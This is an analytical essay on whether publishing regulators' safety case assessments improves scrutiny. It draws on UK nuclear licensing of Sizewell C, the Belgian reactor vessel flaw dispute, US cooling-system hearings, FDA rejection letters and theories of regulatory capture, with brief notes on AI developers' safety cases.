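# Whether publishing safety case assessments improves regulatory scrutiny

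## What a safety case assessment is and what publishing it involves

Some hazardous industries operate under a permissioning regime, in which a company needs a regulator's consent to start or continue an activity. Nuclear power stations and offshore oil platforms in the United Kingdom are both regulated this way. The company that holds or seeks consent (the licensee) must submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The regulator's specialists examine the argument and write a safety case assessment, which gives their judgement and the reasons for it. Only some regulators publish their assessments, and it is an open question whether those that do scrutinise safety cases better.

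*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) traces safety cases to a reaction against design rules. Companies in energy, petrochemicals and transport used compliance with these rules to show that a plant was safe. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that this gave companies little reason to think through the dangers of their own systems. The evidence that safety cases work better is limited. Most practitioners think they work, but sceptics think they create false confidence because a good one is very hard to write and review. If the sceptics are even partly right, assessing safety cases matters a great deal.

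### From safety case to decision

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which licenses nuclear sites in Great Britain, has set out a detailed procedure in which the licensee writes and owns the safety case. In *Safety cases*, a guide for inspectors, ONR asks licensees to write for their own staff first, to allow for independent review, and to point out potential weaknesses in both the design and the argument. Critics can then use the weaknesses that the licensee has pointed out.

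ONR's *Regulatory Permissioning* (2023) describes what happens next. Inspectors confirm that the request needs a regulatory decision, then decide how much work it deserves, given the hazard, the novelty of the proposal and the licensee's record. They examine a sample of the evidence, chosen according to risk, and propose a decision. Colleagues inside ONR challenge the proposed decision, putting in more effort when it is more important, and ONR then tells the licensee the result. Because inspectors examine only a sample, an outsider who has only the assessment learns mainly about the parts they chose, and would need the whole safety case to examine the rest.

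ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026) sets out more formal steps for a new nuclear site. The applicant sends the Chief Nuclear Inspector a dossier that describes the plant, justifies the choice of site, and gives evidence that the organisation can run it safely. ONR assesses the dossier, consults the environmental regulator and drafts a project assessment report, which recommends whether to grant a licence. If inspectors find shortfalls that rule out a licence, they explain them to the applicant and give it a chance to fix them. If the shortfalls remain, the chief inspector can refuse the licence, and gives the applicant written reasons. The applicant has no statutory right of appeal, but it can go to court or ask ONR to review the process.

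Even after granting a licence, ONR requires work to stop at certain stages, called hold points, until it consents again. Hold points typically come before the first concrete is poured for buildings that matter to nuclear safety, before fuel arrives, and before the first chain reaction. The licensee provides a further safety case for each.

Much of the pressure on an applicant comes before any formal decision. ONR advises companies while they prepare and encourages them to apply once it agrees that they are ready. A regulator that works this way will approve most of the applications it receives, however strict it is, so an outsider can learn very little from a list of approvals alone.

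### Three documents, and the papers behind them

A regulator or company can publish the safety case, the assessment of it, or only the decision. Outsiders who see only the decision know that the regulator gave consent. If they see the assessment, they can test the regulator's reasoning, but only against the facts the regulator chose to report. They need the safety case as well to check whether the inspectors missed something. If they see only the safety case, they get the company's side but can't tell whether anyone challenged it.

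All three draw on drafts, meeting notes and arguments among inspectors. Decision transparency means publishing a decision with its reasons, while process transparency means publishing the discussions and drafts that led to it. This distinction follows the one that the American legal scholar Cary Coglianese drew between "reasoned" and "fishbowl" transparency in *The Transparency President* (2009), an essay on open government under Barack Obama. Officials practise reasoned transparency when they explain a decision explicitly, applying principles to evidence and showing why they rejected the alternatives. Fishbowl transparency lets outsiders see how officials behaved, for instance whom they met. Coglianese thought that where government has good grounds to limit fishbowl transparency, the duty to give sound reasons can still discipline officials.

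That is a fair argument for publishing assessments and keeping drafts private, but Coglianese's own account shows a gap in it. A justification can be sound without being a true history of how the regulator reached its decision. ONR defines a project assessment report as a document that "presents the case in support of a regulatory decision". A reader can judge whether that case is sound, but someone who suspects that the regulator has grown too close to the company would also want the drafts and records of the meetings.

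Practice varies widely, even within one country.

| Regime | Safety case | Assessment | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear sites (ONR) | Left to the company, which may release parts | Public, as a project assessment report | Public |
| UK offshore oil and gas | Confidential | Confidential | Implied, since no installation may operate without an accepted safety case |
| US nuclear plants (Nuclear Regulatory Commission) | Public, minus trade secrets and security details | Public, as a staff safety evaluation | Public |
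| AI developers | Public in part, as a risk report | Sometimes public, from an external reviewer | The developer's own, visible when it releases a model |

The United States discloses the most. Its docket, the public file of a licensing case, also includes many of the written questions from the regulator's staff and the company's answers, so readers can see some of the process as well as the decision.

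ONR's *Policy for openness and transparency* (2025) sets a "presumption of disclosure". ONR may withhold material for reasons of security, commercial sensitivity or personal data, or if disclosing it could prejudice enforcement or cause a misunderstanding that increases public risk.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, takes a different approach offshore, which its critics dispute. HSE's index page, *Offshore oil and gas*, links to guidance on how HSE handles safety cases, but not to the cases or the assessments. HSE has reported on the regime as a whole, for example in *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). Some outcomes are also public. HSE is part of the Offshore Major Accident Regulator (OMAR), whose *Quarterly HCR 2026 Q1* (2026) lists leaks by operator and installation. It includes a leak of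 95.9 kilograms of diesel from Ithaca Energy's Alba North in March 2026, which the regulator classed as minor. The public can therefore find out that an installation leaked without being able to read how the regulator assessed the operator's argument that leaks were under control.

### What a published assessment contains: Sizewell C

Sizewell C is a project to build a two-reactor nuclear power station on the Suffolk coast. Its developer applied for a site licence in June 2020. ONR's project assessment report on the application, *Sizewell C Licensing* (2022), covers the developer's organisation, the site, the safety report and the arrangements for meeting the 36 standard licence conditions.

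ONR found that the application met almost all its requirements but withheld the licence for two reasons. The company could not show that it had secure rights to the land. Its shareholder agreement also gave a holding company control of key safety and security policies, whereas ONR expects the licensee itself to have day-to-day control of everything on the site.

The report also explains why ONR waived the usual requirement to mark the site boundary during construction. Fences would keep moving, and the marking work could injure people. ONR accepted the site as suitable, but told the company to do substantial further analysis in certain technical areas before starting safety-related construction. A one-line announcement that the licence was on hold would not have included any of this.

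Specialist reports support the main one. ONR's *Civil engineering assessment of an application by NNB Generation Company (SZC) Ltd* (2022) has a green rating, and ONR's *Internal hazards assessment of an application by NNB Generation Company (SZC) Ltd* (2022) has an amber one. In both, the first step in the review record is for the inspector who writes the report to mark up sensitive nuclear and commercial information in the initial draft, so redaction starts long before publication.

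The sequel, ONR's *Proportionate reassessment of an application by Sizewell C Limited* (2024), recommended the licence. By then the company owned the land and had a new shareholder agreement. The list of unresolved issues is more useful to a critical reader. ONR gives each issue a number, a status and a target date or project milestone for closing it. Issue RI-10940 concerns the turbines. If one broke up, the fragments might hit parts important to the safety of Sizewell B, the power station next door. ONR had asked for passive protection and a justification of the options chosen. In 2024 it judged that considerable work remained but that nothing so far would significantly undermine the future safety case. In RI-11960, ONR asks the company to justify its revised worst case for sea level under climate change. ONR also reported on matters that had no bearing on the licence but might interest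 the public, including fuel failures at a reactor of the same type in Taishan, China.

Such a report leaves out some of the material behind its conclusions. Readers get the inspectors' conclusion about the turbines, but would need the company's analysis to check it. ONR's download page, *Sizewell C nuclear site licence proportionate reassessment reports*, offers five specialist reports alongside the main one, but not the security inspector's update, which the main report only summarises.

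The case also does not show that publication improved the decision. ONR reviewed the shareholder agreement in December 2021, and the company promised in March 2022 to fix the problem, before the report became public that July. ONR published the full 2024 assessment on the day it announced the licence, which was too late for outsiders to affect the grant but well before the construction consent that had to follow. The 2022 report, by contrast, gave outsiders nearly two years to object.

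ONR publishes its reasons for small decisions too. ONR (2025), for example, is a project assessment report on the terms of reference of Sizewell C's nuclear safety committee, which advises the company. This consistency is admirable, but it adds to the number of documents that outside readers have to sort through.

### What would count as better scrutiny

ONR's openness policy aims chiefly to build public confidence and trust, which ONR proposes to measure with surveys and benchmarking. These aims are reasonable, but a regulator could achieve them without judging safety cases any better. *Targeted Transparency* (2022), an American law review article, argues that lawmakers should design rules on government openness around specific, measurable goals for officials' conduct. For safety case assessment, four outcomes would be observable: people find more errors before consent, decisions change,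 companies correct faults faster, and regulators judge less leniently.

None of these is simple to measure. A rise in errors found might mean more careful readers or worse safety cases, so it matters who found each error and when. A changed decision is an improvement only if the new decision is better. Speed of correction is the easiest to track, at least where a regulator publishes numbered issues with target dates, as ONR does. Leniency is the hardest to measure, partly because approval rates mislead for the reason already given. Stricter judgement is also better scrutiny only where the earlier judgement was too lenient, since rejecting a safe plant is a mistake too.

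Coglianese adds that transparency has no obvious unit of measurement, and that many other things affect the quality of a decision. He also suggests that transparency may have diminishing returns, so that the first disclosures in a secretive system change officials' behaviour more than further disclosures in an already open one. If so, publishing offshore assessments for the first time would have more effect than adding more material to the American docket.

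Most of the hoped-for benefit depends on what happens after the regulator publishes the assessment. Someone competent must read it and find a fault, the regulator or the company must listen, and the decision or the plant must then change. Any of these steps can fail even if the earlier ones succeed, and a longer or more candid assessment doesn't help if nobody qualified reads it. If, for illustration, reading, finding a fault, being heard and making a change each happened half the time, given the previous step, one published assessment in sixteen would make a difference.

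Officials who expect readers may take more care in advance, so publication can help even if no outsider ever finds a problem. Coglianese describes this preventive effect alongside the more familiar one, in which an informed public supplies new facts and objections. But the preventive effect still depends on people reading the reports, because inspectors who learn over the years that nobody does have less reason to write with critics in mind.

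Buhl and colleagues describe a process in which a developer writes the safety case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker acts on it. ONR is both reviewer and decision-maker. AI developers mostly face external reviewers instead of a licensing regulator. These reviewers assess the developer's safety case or risk report, sometimes with non-public evidence and on terms of access that they negotiate with the developer. The last step is weaker for AI because the developer usually decides whether to release its own model. A reviewer who finds a serious fault cannot block the release, and can only try to persuade the developer or make the fault public.

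## What outside experts find in published assessments

In 2012 the operator of two Belgian nuclear reactors found thousands of flaws in their pressure vessels. The regulator published the operator's safety cases along with its own assessments, and outside specialists disputed them for years.

### Thousands of flaws at Doel 3 and Tihange 2

A pressure vessel is the steel container that holds a reactor's fuel and the hot water around it. Safety analysts assume the vessel will never break, so its safety case has to show that existing cracks will not grow while the reactor runs.

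Belgium's nuclear regulator, the Federal Agency for Nuclear Control (FANC), describes in *Flaw indications in the reactor pressure vessels* (2015) how the operator, Electrabel, found flaws in two reactors. In June 2012, Electrabel was checking Doel 3 for a kind of damage that had turned up at a French plant. It found none, but the ultrasonic scans showed several thousand flaws deeper in the steel. In September it found similar but fewer flaws at Tihange 2.

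Electrabel submitted a safety case for each reactor that December, arguing that the flaws were hydrogen flakes, thin internal cracks that hydrogen can open in thick steel as it cools during manufacture. The flakes lay almost parallel to the vessel wall, so the pressure inside the vessel did little to pull them open. Electrabel concluded that they had been there for 30 years and were not growing significantly.

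FANC put these documents on its website, so Ilse Tweer, a consultant, could cite the Doel 3 safety case and FANC's provisional evaluation directly when she criticised them for INRAG (2018), a network of nuclear risk specialists. In that evaluation, published in January 2013, FANC set 16 requirements, of which Electrabel had to meet 11 before restarting and 5 afterwards. FANC also asked an international board of experts to review the safety case independently (FANC, 2013). FANC approved the restart in May, and both reactors were running again in June.

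Tests for two of the five later requirements gave unfavorable results. One requirement was to prove that the ultrasonic scanner measured flakes correctly. In February 2014 Electrabel compared scans of a steel test block with the flakes it found by cutting the block open, and many were larger than the scanner had indicated. The other was to test flaked steel under radiation. In March a sample from a rejected steam generator became much more brittle than Electrabel's formula predicted. Electrabel shut both reactors early. Bel V, FANC's technical subsidiary, wrote in *Quasi-laminar flaw indications in the Doel 3 and Tihange 2* (2015) that the results "made invalid" the 2012 safety case's assessment for continued operation.

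These were arguably the most serious faults found in the safety cases, and they were revealed by tests that FANC had ordered, not by outside readers. But FANC had let the reactors run for about nine months before the results came in. FANC had warned in its January 2013 evaluation that there was very little data on irradiated steel with flakes, so a critic with access to that evaluation could fairly have asked why FANC did not wait for the results before allowing the restart.

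### The dispute over growing cracks

The best-known outside criticism was that the flakes could grow while the reactors ran. Walter Bogaerts, a materials scientist at KU Leuven, and Digby Macdonald, a corrosion specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued this publicly in February 2015. Around then, FANC raised its flaw counts from 8,000 to 13,000 at Doel 3 and from 2,000 to 3,000 at Tihange 2. Its head, Jan Bens, attributed the increase to better measurement, according to VRT NWS's *Belgium to sacrifice one nuclear reactor in vessel crack scare?*.

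Bogaerts had run a Belgian nuclear waste company for five years and did not oppose nuclear power. In a 2016 interview with Knack, *De scheuren in Doel 3 en Tihange 2 kunnen groeien*, he accepted that the flaws had started in manufacture but doubted that they had always been so large. He explained that single hydrogen atoms from the cooling water can slip between the iron atoms of the vessel wall until they reach a cavity, such as a flake, where they pair up into hydrogen gas. He believed that the gas could not escape, so over the years the pressure would rise and the steel around the cavity would become brittle, until the crack spread. Engineers in the petrochemical industry know and fear this process. Bogaerts expected it to happen in a reactor too, but much more slowly.

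So the dispute was over how high the pressure could get. FANC collected the replies in its *Doel 3 & Tihange 2 RPV issue* (2015). Peter Scott, a corrosion expert whom Bogaerts himself had recommended, calculated that the pressure in a flake could not significantly exceed the level set by the hydrogen dissolved in the cooling water, which is about a third of an atmosphere at operating temperature and two atmospheres when cold. Peter Andresen of General Electric argued that gas can escape from a flake, because the molecules can split again and the atoms can move through the wall and out the other side. Electrabel added that if hydrogen from the water had fed the flakes, the largest should have been near the water, but they were 40 to 60 millimetres deep.

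FANC also reconvened a group of four Belgian professors to examine the hypothesis. They agreed that flakes would not grow from hydrogen at operating temperature, but pointed out that Electrabel had not calculated how hydrogen pressure and the stress from rapid cooling in an emergency would together affect the worst flakes. They also thought that Electrabel had explained its model too briefly for them to judge how cautious it was.

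Electrabel supplied the calculations in October 2015. For a normal cool-down, it assumed a pressure of 100 bar inside a flake, although it expected about 1 bar, and found that this made little difference. In an accident with a small leak, the stress on the flakes would peak after about 1,000 seconds and the hydrogen pressure only after several days, so the two peaks would not coincide. FANC accepted the answer and on 12 November authorised both reactors to run until they were 40 years old, with a new inspection after the next operating cycle and at least every three years after that.

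Later inspections support FANC. Nuclear Engineering International reported that FANC's published results from 2016 and 2017 showed no new flakes and no growth. World Nuclear News' *No increase in Tihange 2 hydrogen flakes* describes a further inspection with the same result and a Brussels court ruling that upheld the decision to restart Tihange 2. Bogaerts had declined to say how fast the cracks might grow, so a few years of inspections make fast growth very unlikely but can't refute him completely.

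Both reactors have since closed, and no one has settled the argument by examining the flakes in the vessels. An early critique on the website of NIRS, an American anti-nuclear group, pointed out that engineers could not take samples without destroying a vessel. Engie, Electrabel's parent company, took samples in the winter of 2024–25, but to measure radiation in order to classify the waste, according to The Brussels Times' *Reactors in Doel and Tihange unlikely to be restarted after vessel sampling* (2026).

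Bogaerts and Macdonald were probably wrong about the danger, but their challenge led other experts to a real gap in the safety case. Electrabel filled it before FANC gave consent, which is one of the improvements publication is supposed to bring. The decision didn't change much. FANC noted that the new inspections matched what Bogaerts had asked for, but it had already required a follow-up inspection in 2013.

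It is also unclear how much publication contributed to this. Bogaerts says he contacted the head of FANC in the summer of 2012, when he first heard about the flaws. Electrabel had not yet written a safety case, so there was no assessment to read. He says he got a hearing only after a television journalist took up his theory in 2015, and FANC's own account also places the public statements before the investigation. Press coverage seems to have prompted FANC to act. FANC's published evaluation helped in a smaller way by giving critics a specific claim to challenge, namely that metal fatigue was the only way the flakes could grow.

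### The American hearings on emergency core cooling

Belgian critics could send FANC their arguments but could not cross-examine its staff. American critics were able to cross-examine their regulator's staff in 1972, in a dispute over emergency core cooling systems. These systems flood a reactor with water to keep the fuel from melting if a pipe breaks and the normal coolant escapes.

The regulator was then the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which also had the job of promoting nuclear power. In small-scale tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, much of the emergency water escaped through the simulated break without reaching the simulated core. The AEC responded in June 1971 with interim criteria, one of which required companies to calculate that the metal tubes around their fuel would stay below 2,300°F (1,260°C) in such an accident. Within weeks, the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded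 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a technical critique led by authors including the physicist Henry Kendall and the economist Daniel Ford. The group and dozens of local organisations contested the criteria, and the AEC called a public hearing on them.

The hearing ran, with breaks, from January 1972 until the middle of 1973, filling 125 days of sessions and more than 22,000 pages of transcript. The critics had read the test reports and the AEC's published criteria, but their best material came from internal papers and testimony. Memos that the AEC disclosed showed that two of its own specialists, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had warned shortly before the interim criteria came out that nobody could predict the systems' performance with enough assurance to base licences on it. Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which did safety research for the AEC, also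 testified that they were doubtful. One of them, Philip Rittenhouse, named colleagues who shared his doubts.

In December 1973 the AEC issued final criteria that lowered the temperature limit to 2,200°F (1,204°C), capped oxidation of the tubes at 17 per cent of their thickness, and prescribed in detail how companies must do the calculations. The Union of Concerned Scientists thought the criteria fell far short. Still, the AEC had tightened a rule for the whole industry after outsiders challenged it in public, which is much more than the Belgian critics achieved.

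It is harder to say whether the stricter rule was better. In 1988 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the AEC's successor, allowed companies to use more realistic calculations, because years of further experiments had shown that the 1973 methods overstated the danger. But in 1973 the AEC's own experts were divided and the large experiments had not yet taken place, so the extra caution looks reasonable.

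The case supports publishing assessments less directly than it first appears. The hearing was about a general rule, not one company's safety case. More importantly, the interim criteria alone did not reveal that AEC specialists disagreed with them. Outsiders learned that from memos and from questioning witnesses under oath, which are forms of process transparency. If the AEC had published only its final reasoning, it could have hidden the disagreement.

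### What drug reviews revealed

Drug approval has produced better measurements. A company that wants to sell a medicine in the United States submits its trial results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose reviewers reanalyse the data and write an assessment. The FDA publishes much of the assessment once it approves the drug. Companies and researchers also report trials in medical journals, so outsiders can compare two accounts of the same trial, a check that has no real equivalent in nuclear safety.

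In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had once reviewed drugs for the FDA, and his colleagues compared the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants with the journal articles on the same trials. The reviews covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and all but one of those were published. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made the result look positive, and only 3 were published with results that matched the FDA's judgement. As a result, 94 per cent of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA had judged only 51 per cent of all 74 positive. The journal articles also made the drugs look about a third more effective on average than the FDA's data did.

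This is strong evidence that published assessments can contain important facts that are hard to find elsewhere, but it isn't evidence that publication improved the FDA's scrutiny. The reviewers had already seen the negative trials and had approved all 12 drugs anyway, so only doctors, patients and other researchers learned something new.

Reporting has since improved. When Turner and other colleagues repeated the study for four newer antidepressants in 2022, they found that journals had accurately reported 47 per cent of the negative trials, up from 11 per cent for the older drugs. The 2008 study may have helped, but new laws and journal policies requiring researchers to register their trials also did, and no one can separate the effects.

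Turner's method works only for approved drugs, because for a long time the FDA kept its rejections secret. When the FDA turns down an application, it sends the company a "complete response letter" that lists the problems, and the company decides what to tell the public. Peter Lurie and colleagues, who worked at the FDA and could read the letters, examined 61 of them from 2008 to 2013 in *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs and associated public announcements from sponsors* (2015). They split each letter into separate statements and looked for a match in the company's press release.

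Companies disclosed 93 of the 687 statements in the FDA's letters, or 14 per cent. They issued no press release for 11 of the letters, and their releases for another 13 matched nothing in the letter. The FDA had asked for a new trial of safety or effectiveness in 32 letters, and 19 press releases mentioned the request. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, which only one company disclosed.

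The FDA has since changed its policy. In July 2025 it published more than 200 rejection letters, but only for drugs it later approved, which left out the most interesting cases. In September it added 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to release new letters promptly after sending them. It still redacts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Outsiders can now repeat Lurie's comparison, and a company that misdescribes a rejection risks being exposed within days.

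The main lesson for safety cases is that a published assessment lets readers check whether a nuclear operator or an AI developer has summarised its own safety case honestly for the public. That is valuable even if the regulator learns nothing from the assessment.

### Why good criticism often comes to nothing

Outsiders often lack the data they need. The Brussels Times reported that engineers from Leuven had studied FANC's technical documents and concluded that hydrogen could not be the only cause of the flaws. René Boonen, also at Leuven, quantified a similar objection in *Unsolved problems of the material structure of the Doel 3 / Tihange 2* (2018). If hydrogen left over from manufacture had caused the flakes, there must have been enough of it to fill them, but he calculated that there was enough for at most 1,500 of the 11,600 flakes in the lower part of one vessel. He called on Electrabel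 to work out the full hydrogen balance, which he could not do without the company's data. The later inspections don't settle this, since flakes that have stopped growing still need an explanation. But an objection is easy to leave unanswered when only the company has the data to test it.

After Bogaerts and Macdonald presented their concerns in April 2015, Bogaerts received an offer to lead a paid study, but he turned it down because the secrecy clause was stricter than he thought an academic could accept. He was therefore not allowed to watch the other experts' presentations at the next hearing, in May, though he could give his own at the end. One expert then attacked his theory with data from a talk Bogaerts had missed. He says he later found out that the data were for a nickel alloy, not the steel in the vessels. This is his account, and FANC's case did not rest on that one exchange, but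 it is hard to see what FANC gained by keeping its best-known critic from seeing the evidence against his theory.

Very few people can review these assessments. Bogaerts complained that FANC's panels had plenty of specialists in mechanics and nuclear physics but hardly any in corrosion. FANC used the same Belgian professor on two of its panels, and an American expert on one panel came from the laboratory that did a separate review. FANC presented these overlaps as useful links between the groups. They may have been, but they also suggest that the field is small. Many of the effective critics also had inside experience, without which they might not have known which parts of an assessment to doubt. Turner had worked for the FDA, Lurie's team still did, and Bogaerts had run a nuclear company.

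Timing matters just as much. FANC dated its final evaluation 12 November 2015, and Tihange 2 restarted on 14 December. The Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament published a detailed critique, *Flawed Reactor Pressure Vessels in the Belgian NPPS* (2016), on 14 January, a month too late to influence the restart. Two months is quick for a review of this kind, so the schedule was the problem. FANC had done better in 2013, when it published a provisional evaluation in January and decided in May.

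Finally, a regulator can ignore most of what it receives. The German government was harder to ignore than private critics, so it fared better. According to the German Environment Ministry (2016), the ministry sent FANC questions about the two reactors and received written answers in February 2016, followed by a meeting. In April the ministry's expert body, the Reactor Safety Commission, found no concrete evidence that the safety margins were exhausted, but could not confirm that they were reliably respected. Germany asked Belgium to shut the reactors as a precaution, and Belgium refused.

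The technical discussion continued regardless. According to the German Environment Ministry's *Reactor Safety Commission opinion published*, by July 2018 the German experts considered most of their questions resolved, and Belgium had agreed to joint experiments on the one that remained. This may be the most productive outside challenge in the Belgian case. Qualified readers raised questions and the regulator kept answering them, though the answers came after the restart.

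### Whether confidential peer review would do as well

A regulator can pay the right specialists to criticise an assessment, show them everything, and get their comments before it decides, without publishing anything. On this view, publication is a slow and unreliable way to find a few extra reviewers.

The Belgian record gives this argument a good deal of support. After the brittleness result of 2014, FANC set up an International Review Board of nine specialists from seven countries. The board met in November 2014, judged that Electrabel's studies were not yet mature enough, and asked for more information. Electrabel also tried alternative calculations the board suggested. By August 2015, eight members had no major concerns about how Electrabel estimated the toughness of the steel, according to FANC's *Doel 3 and Tihange 2 issue International Review Board Final Report* (2015). The board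 had examined the central question more closely than outside critics could have.

But commissioned reviewers answer the questions that the regulator asks. FANC asked this board only about the properties of the steel. The board took Electrabel's flaw measurements and stress calculations as given, and it was not asked whether corrosion could make the flakes grow. FANC's earlier board, in 2013, had considered how the flaws might change over time, and FANC had then ruled out growth from hydrogen. The question stayed closed until a public challenge, and the professors noticed the missing emergency calculation only after that. Perhaps a corrosion specialist on the first board would have noticed it two years earlier. But a regulator can't be sure of choosing the right specialists, and publication allows the ones it overlooked to comment.

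Publication also lets outsiders check how the regulator uses its reviewers' advice. The board's ninth member dissented and listed ten concerns, including that the steel around the flakes might be weaker than the steel Electrabel had tested and that the stress calculations seemed to leave out stresses remaining from manufacture. FANC printed the dissent as an appendix to the board's report, but the executive summary of FANC's own final evaluation mentions the board without mentioning the dissent. If the review had been confidential, the public would have had to rely on FANC's account of what the experts thought.

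Published assessments can also reveal possible conflicts of interest. FANC hired Oak Ridge National Laboratory to check the whole structural argument with its own calculations, and the laboratory found ample safety margins. FANC disclosed in a footnote that Electrabel had paid the same laboratory for different calculations in 2012. It also reported that the review ran from September 2015 to 11 November, the day before FANC's decision. This doesn't show that the review was poor, but readers can take it into account. Bogaerts did, and argued that Oak Ridge had come in too late and had ignored the chemistry.

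Commissioned review is probably better than publication at finding technical errors, and a regulator that can afford only one should choose commissioned review. Publishing the review's results costs little more and makes it harder for the regulator to pick friendly reviewers, ask them narrow questions or leave out answers it dislikes.

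## Whether publicity makes regulators stricter

Regulatory capture is a regulator's drift towards serving the companies it regulates instead of the public. It can weaken a safety case assessment even if nobody takes a bribe. A captured regulator might prefer friendly reviewers because it no longer wants to find faults. An inspector who likes and trusts a licensee might concentrate on the parts of the safety case the company is proudest of, or accept a promise of later work in place of evidence. Inspectors make such judgements all the time, so even a colleague reading the file would struggle to tell leniency from an honest opinion. Supporters of publication hope that outside readers will make leniency riskier for inspectors, which would give companies less reason to court them.

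### How cooperation turns into capture

The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite made a well-known proposal for controlling capture in the article *Tripartism* (1991) and developed it in the book *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They reasoned that regulation works better when the regulator and the company cooperate, which they learn to do by dealing with each other repeatedly. But repeated dealings also give the company time to win the regulator over.

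Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky had earlier studied 96 Australian regulators. The agencies that preferred cooperation to prosecution tended to oversee few companies in a single industry, send the same inspectors back to the same firms, and hire from the industry. Ayres and Braithwaite pointed out that this pattern is consistent with both healthy cooperation and capture. Nuclear regulation follows a similar pattern, since a regulator deals with a handful of licensees for decades and can hardly find specialists who have never worked for one. Regulators can rotate inspectors or limit their discretion, but then they lose much of the benefit of cooperation.

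Ayres and Braithwaite used a model from the political scientist John Scholz to show how capture causes harm. In the model, a company has to cut its sulphur pollution, and the regulator chooses between flexible and strict enforcement. The table shows the sulphur removed each year and the company's annual cost.

| | Regulator is flexible | Regulator enforces every rule |
|---|---|---|
| Company cooperates | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
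| Company evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

Whatever the other side does, the company saves money by evading and the regulator removes more sulphur by being strict. If both follow these incentives, they remove 75 tons at a cost of $3 million, which is worse for both than removing 100 tons for $2 million. They can escape this prisoner's dilemma if they expect to meet again often enough. The regulator stays flexible until the company evades, then enforces strictly until the company cooperates again. The company cooperates because it knows that evasion will cost it more later.

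A captured regulator no longer wants to retaliate. Ayres and Braithwaite represent capture by a number α between 0 and 1, the weight the regulator gives to the company's interests. The public's interests get a weight of 1 − α. To apply this to Scholz's figures, suppose that removing 25 tons of sulphur is worth $1 million to the public. If the regulator ignores evasion instead of punishing it, the company saves $2 million and the public loses $1 million. The regulator will therefore prefer to do nothing if 2α > 1 − α, which is true when α is above one third. So a regulator could give the public's interests almost twice as much weight as the company's and still choose not to punish evasion.

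Some sympathy for the company is useful, though. When a company cooperates by finding a cheaper way to cut pollution, a strict regulator could still insist on the expensive equipment in the rulebook, which would cost the company $2 million and remove another $1 million worth of sulphur. A regulator with α above one third would not insist. Ayres and Braithwaite call this kind of sympathy "efficient capture" when it lets the two sides start cooperating. But with these figures, the regulator becomes reasonable towards honest companies at the same value of α at which it becomes soft on dishonest ones. Ayres and Braithwaite concluded that regulators also need people around them who disapprove of both making unreasonable demands and tolerating cheating.

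### Tripartism

They proposed bringing in a public interest group, such as an environmental group or a trade union, as a third party. Under this arrangement, called tripartism, the group gets all the information that the regulator has, takes part in negotiations between the regulator and the company, and has the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute. Most Australian states had recently taken steps in this direction on workplace safety, for example by letting elected worker representatives accompany inspectors and receive the inspectors' reports.

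A company that wants to cheat then has to win over every group as well as the regulator, because any one of them can enforce the law. If there are N groups, and each costs as much to win over as the regulator, the total cost is N + 1 times as high, but the gain from cheating is the same. In Scholz's example, evasion saves a company $1 million a year compared with cooperating. If winning over each body cost $300,000 a year, winning over the regulator alone would be profitable, but winning over the regulator and three groups would cost $1.2 million a year, more than the company would save.

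Companies can capture public interest groups too. Ayres and Braithwaite answered this with "contestable guardianship", by analogy with markets in which a dominant firm keeps its prices low for fear that a competitor will enter. If a company captures a group's leaders, members can replace them or leave and start another group. Members can only do this if they can find out what their leaders agreed to, so Ayres and Braithwaite wanted information on regulatory deals to be freely available to the members of many groups. They also thought that some campaigners, such as the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, could not be bought.

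A note in *Tripartism* describes how contestability worked at the Australian Federation of Consumer Organizations in the early 1980s, when one of the two authors worked there. The federation had the resources to sit on only about 50 of the committees that wrote Australia's product standards. It sometimes declined a seat on another committee "for the time being" but asked for the drafts and minutes, which reminded the members that it could still join. This part of the theory most resembles publishing an assessment. Reading takes much less effort than taking part, and a regulator that knows a group is reading may take its interests into account.

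The opposite danger is that a group will be too aggressive. Scholz compared 34 American states and found that workplace safety enforcement was less effective where workers filed more complaints. Ayres and Braithwaite replied that weak enforcement might cause the complaints, and that people who have no other part in regulation will naturally use the one power they have. They argued that better information makes groups more reasonable. In the table, strict enforcement removes 25 more tons of sulphur whether the company is cooperating or not, so a group that can't tell whether a company is cooperating will always demand it, while a group that can tell has a reason to leave cooperative companies alone.

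Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledged that all this is theory. *Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, a critique of the book, objects that they did not take seriously enough the many subtle ways interest groups exert influence. Publication also provides much less than tripartism, since someone who reads an ONR assessment has no seat in the negotiations and can't prosecute the licensee. Ayres and Braithwaite thought no one would take a group's submissions seriously unless it had the right to go to court. Their theory is therefore a good argument for publication with some right of challenge, and a weaker one for publication alone.

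### When leniency pays

A simple hypothetical calculation shows what publication by itself would have to achieve. Suppose an assessor has noticed a fault in a safety case and is deciding whether to overlook it. Overlooking it brings a benefit B, which could be as innocent as avoiding a month of arguments with the company. If the fault comes out, the assessor suffers a loss L, mostly to their reputation. The assessor can expect to gain from leniency when B > p × L, where p is the chance that the fault comes out.

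Outside readers expose a fault that an assessor has overlooked only if someone reads the assessment, spots the fault and is heard. The chance of exposure is the chance of the first step multiplied by the chance of each later step, given that the earlier ones have happened. Suppose the assessor would lose 20 times as much from exposure as it would gain by overlooking the fault. It then has a reason to be strict only if the chance of exposure is above 5 per cent.

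| Situation | Read | Spotted | Heard | p | p × L | Does leniency pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three steps work fairly well | 80% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 4.0 | No |
| Hardly anyone reads it | 5% | 50% | 50% | 1.25% | 0.25 | Yes |
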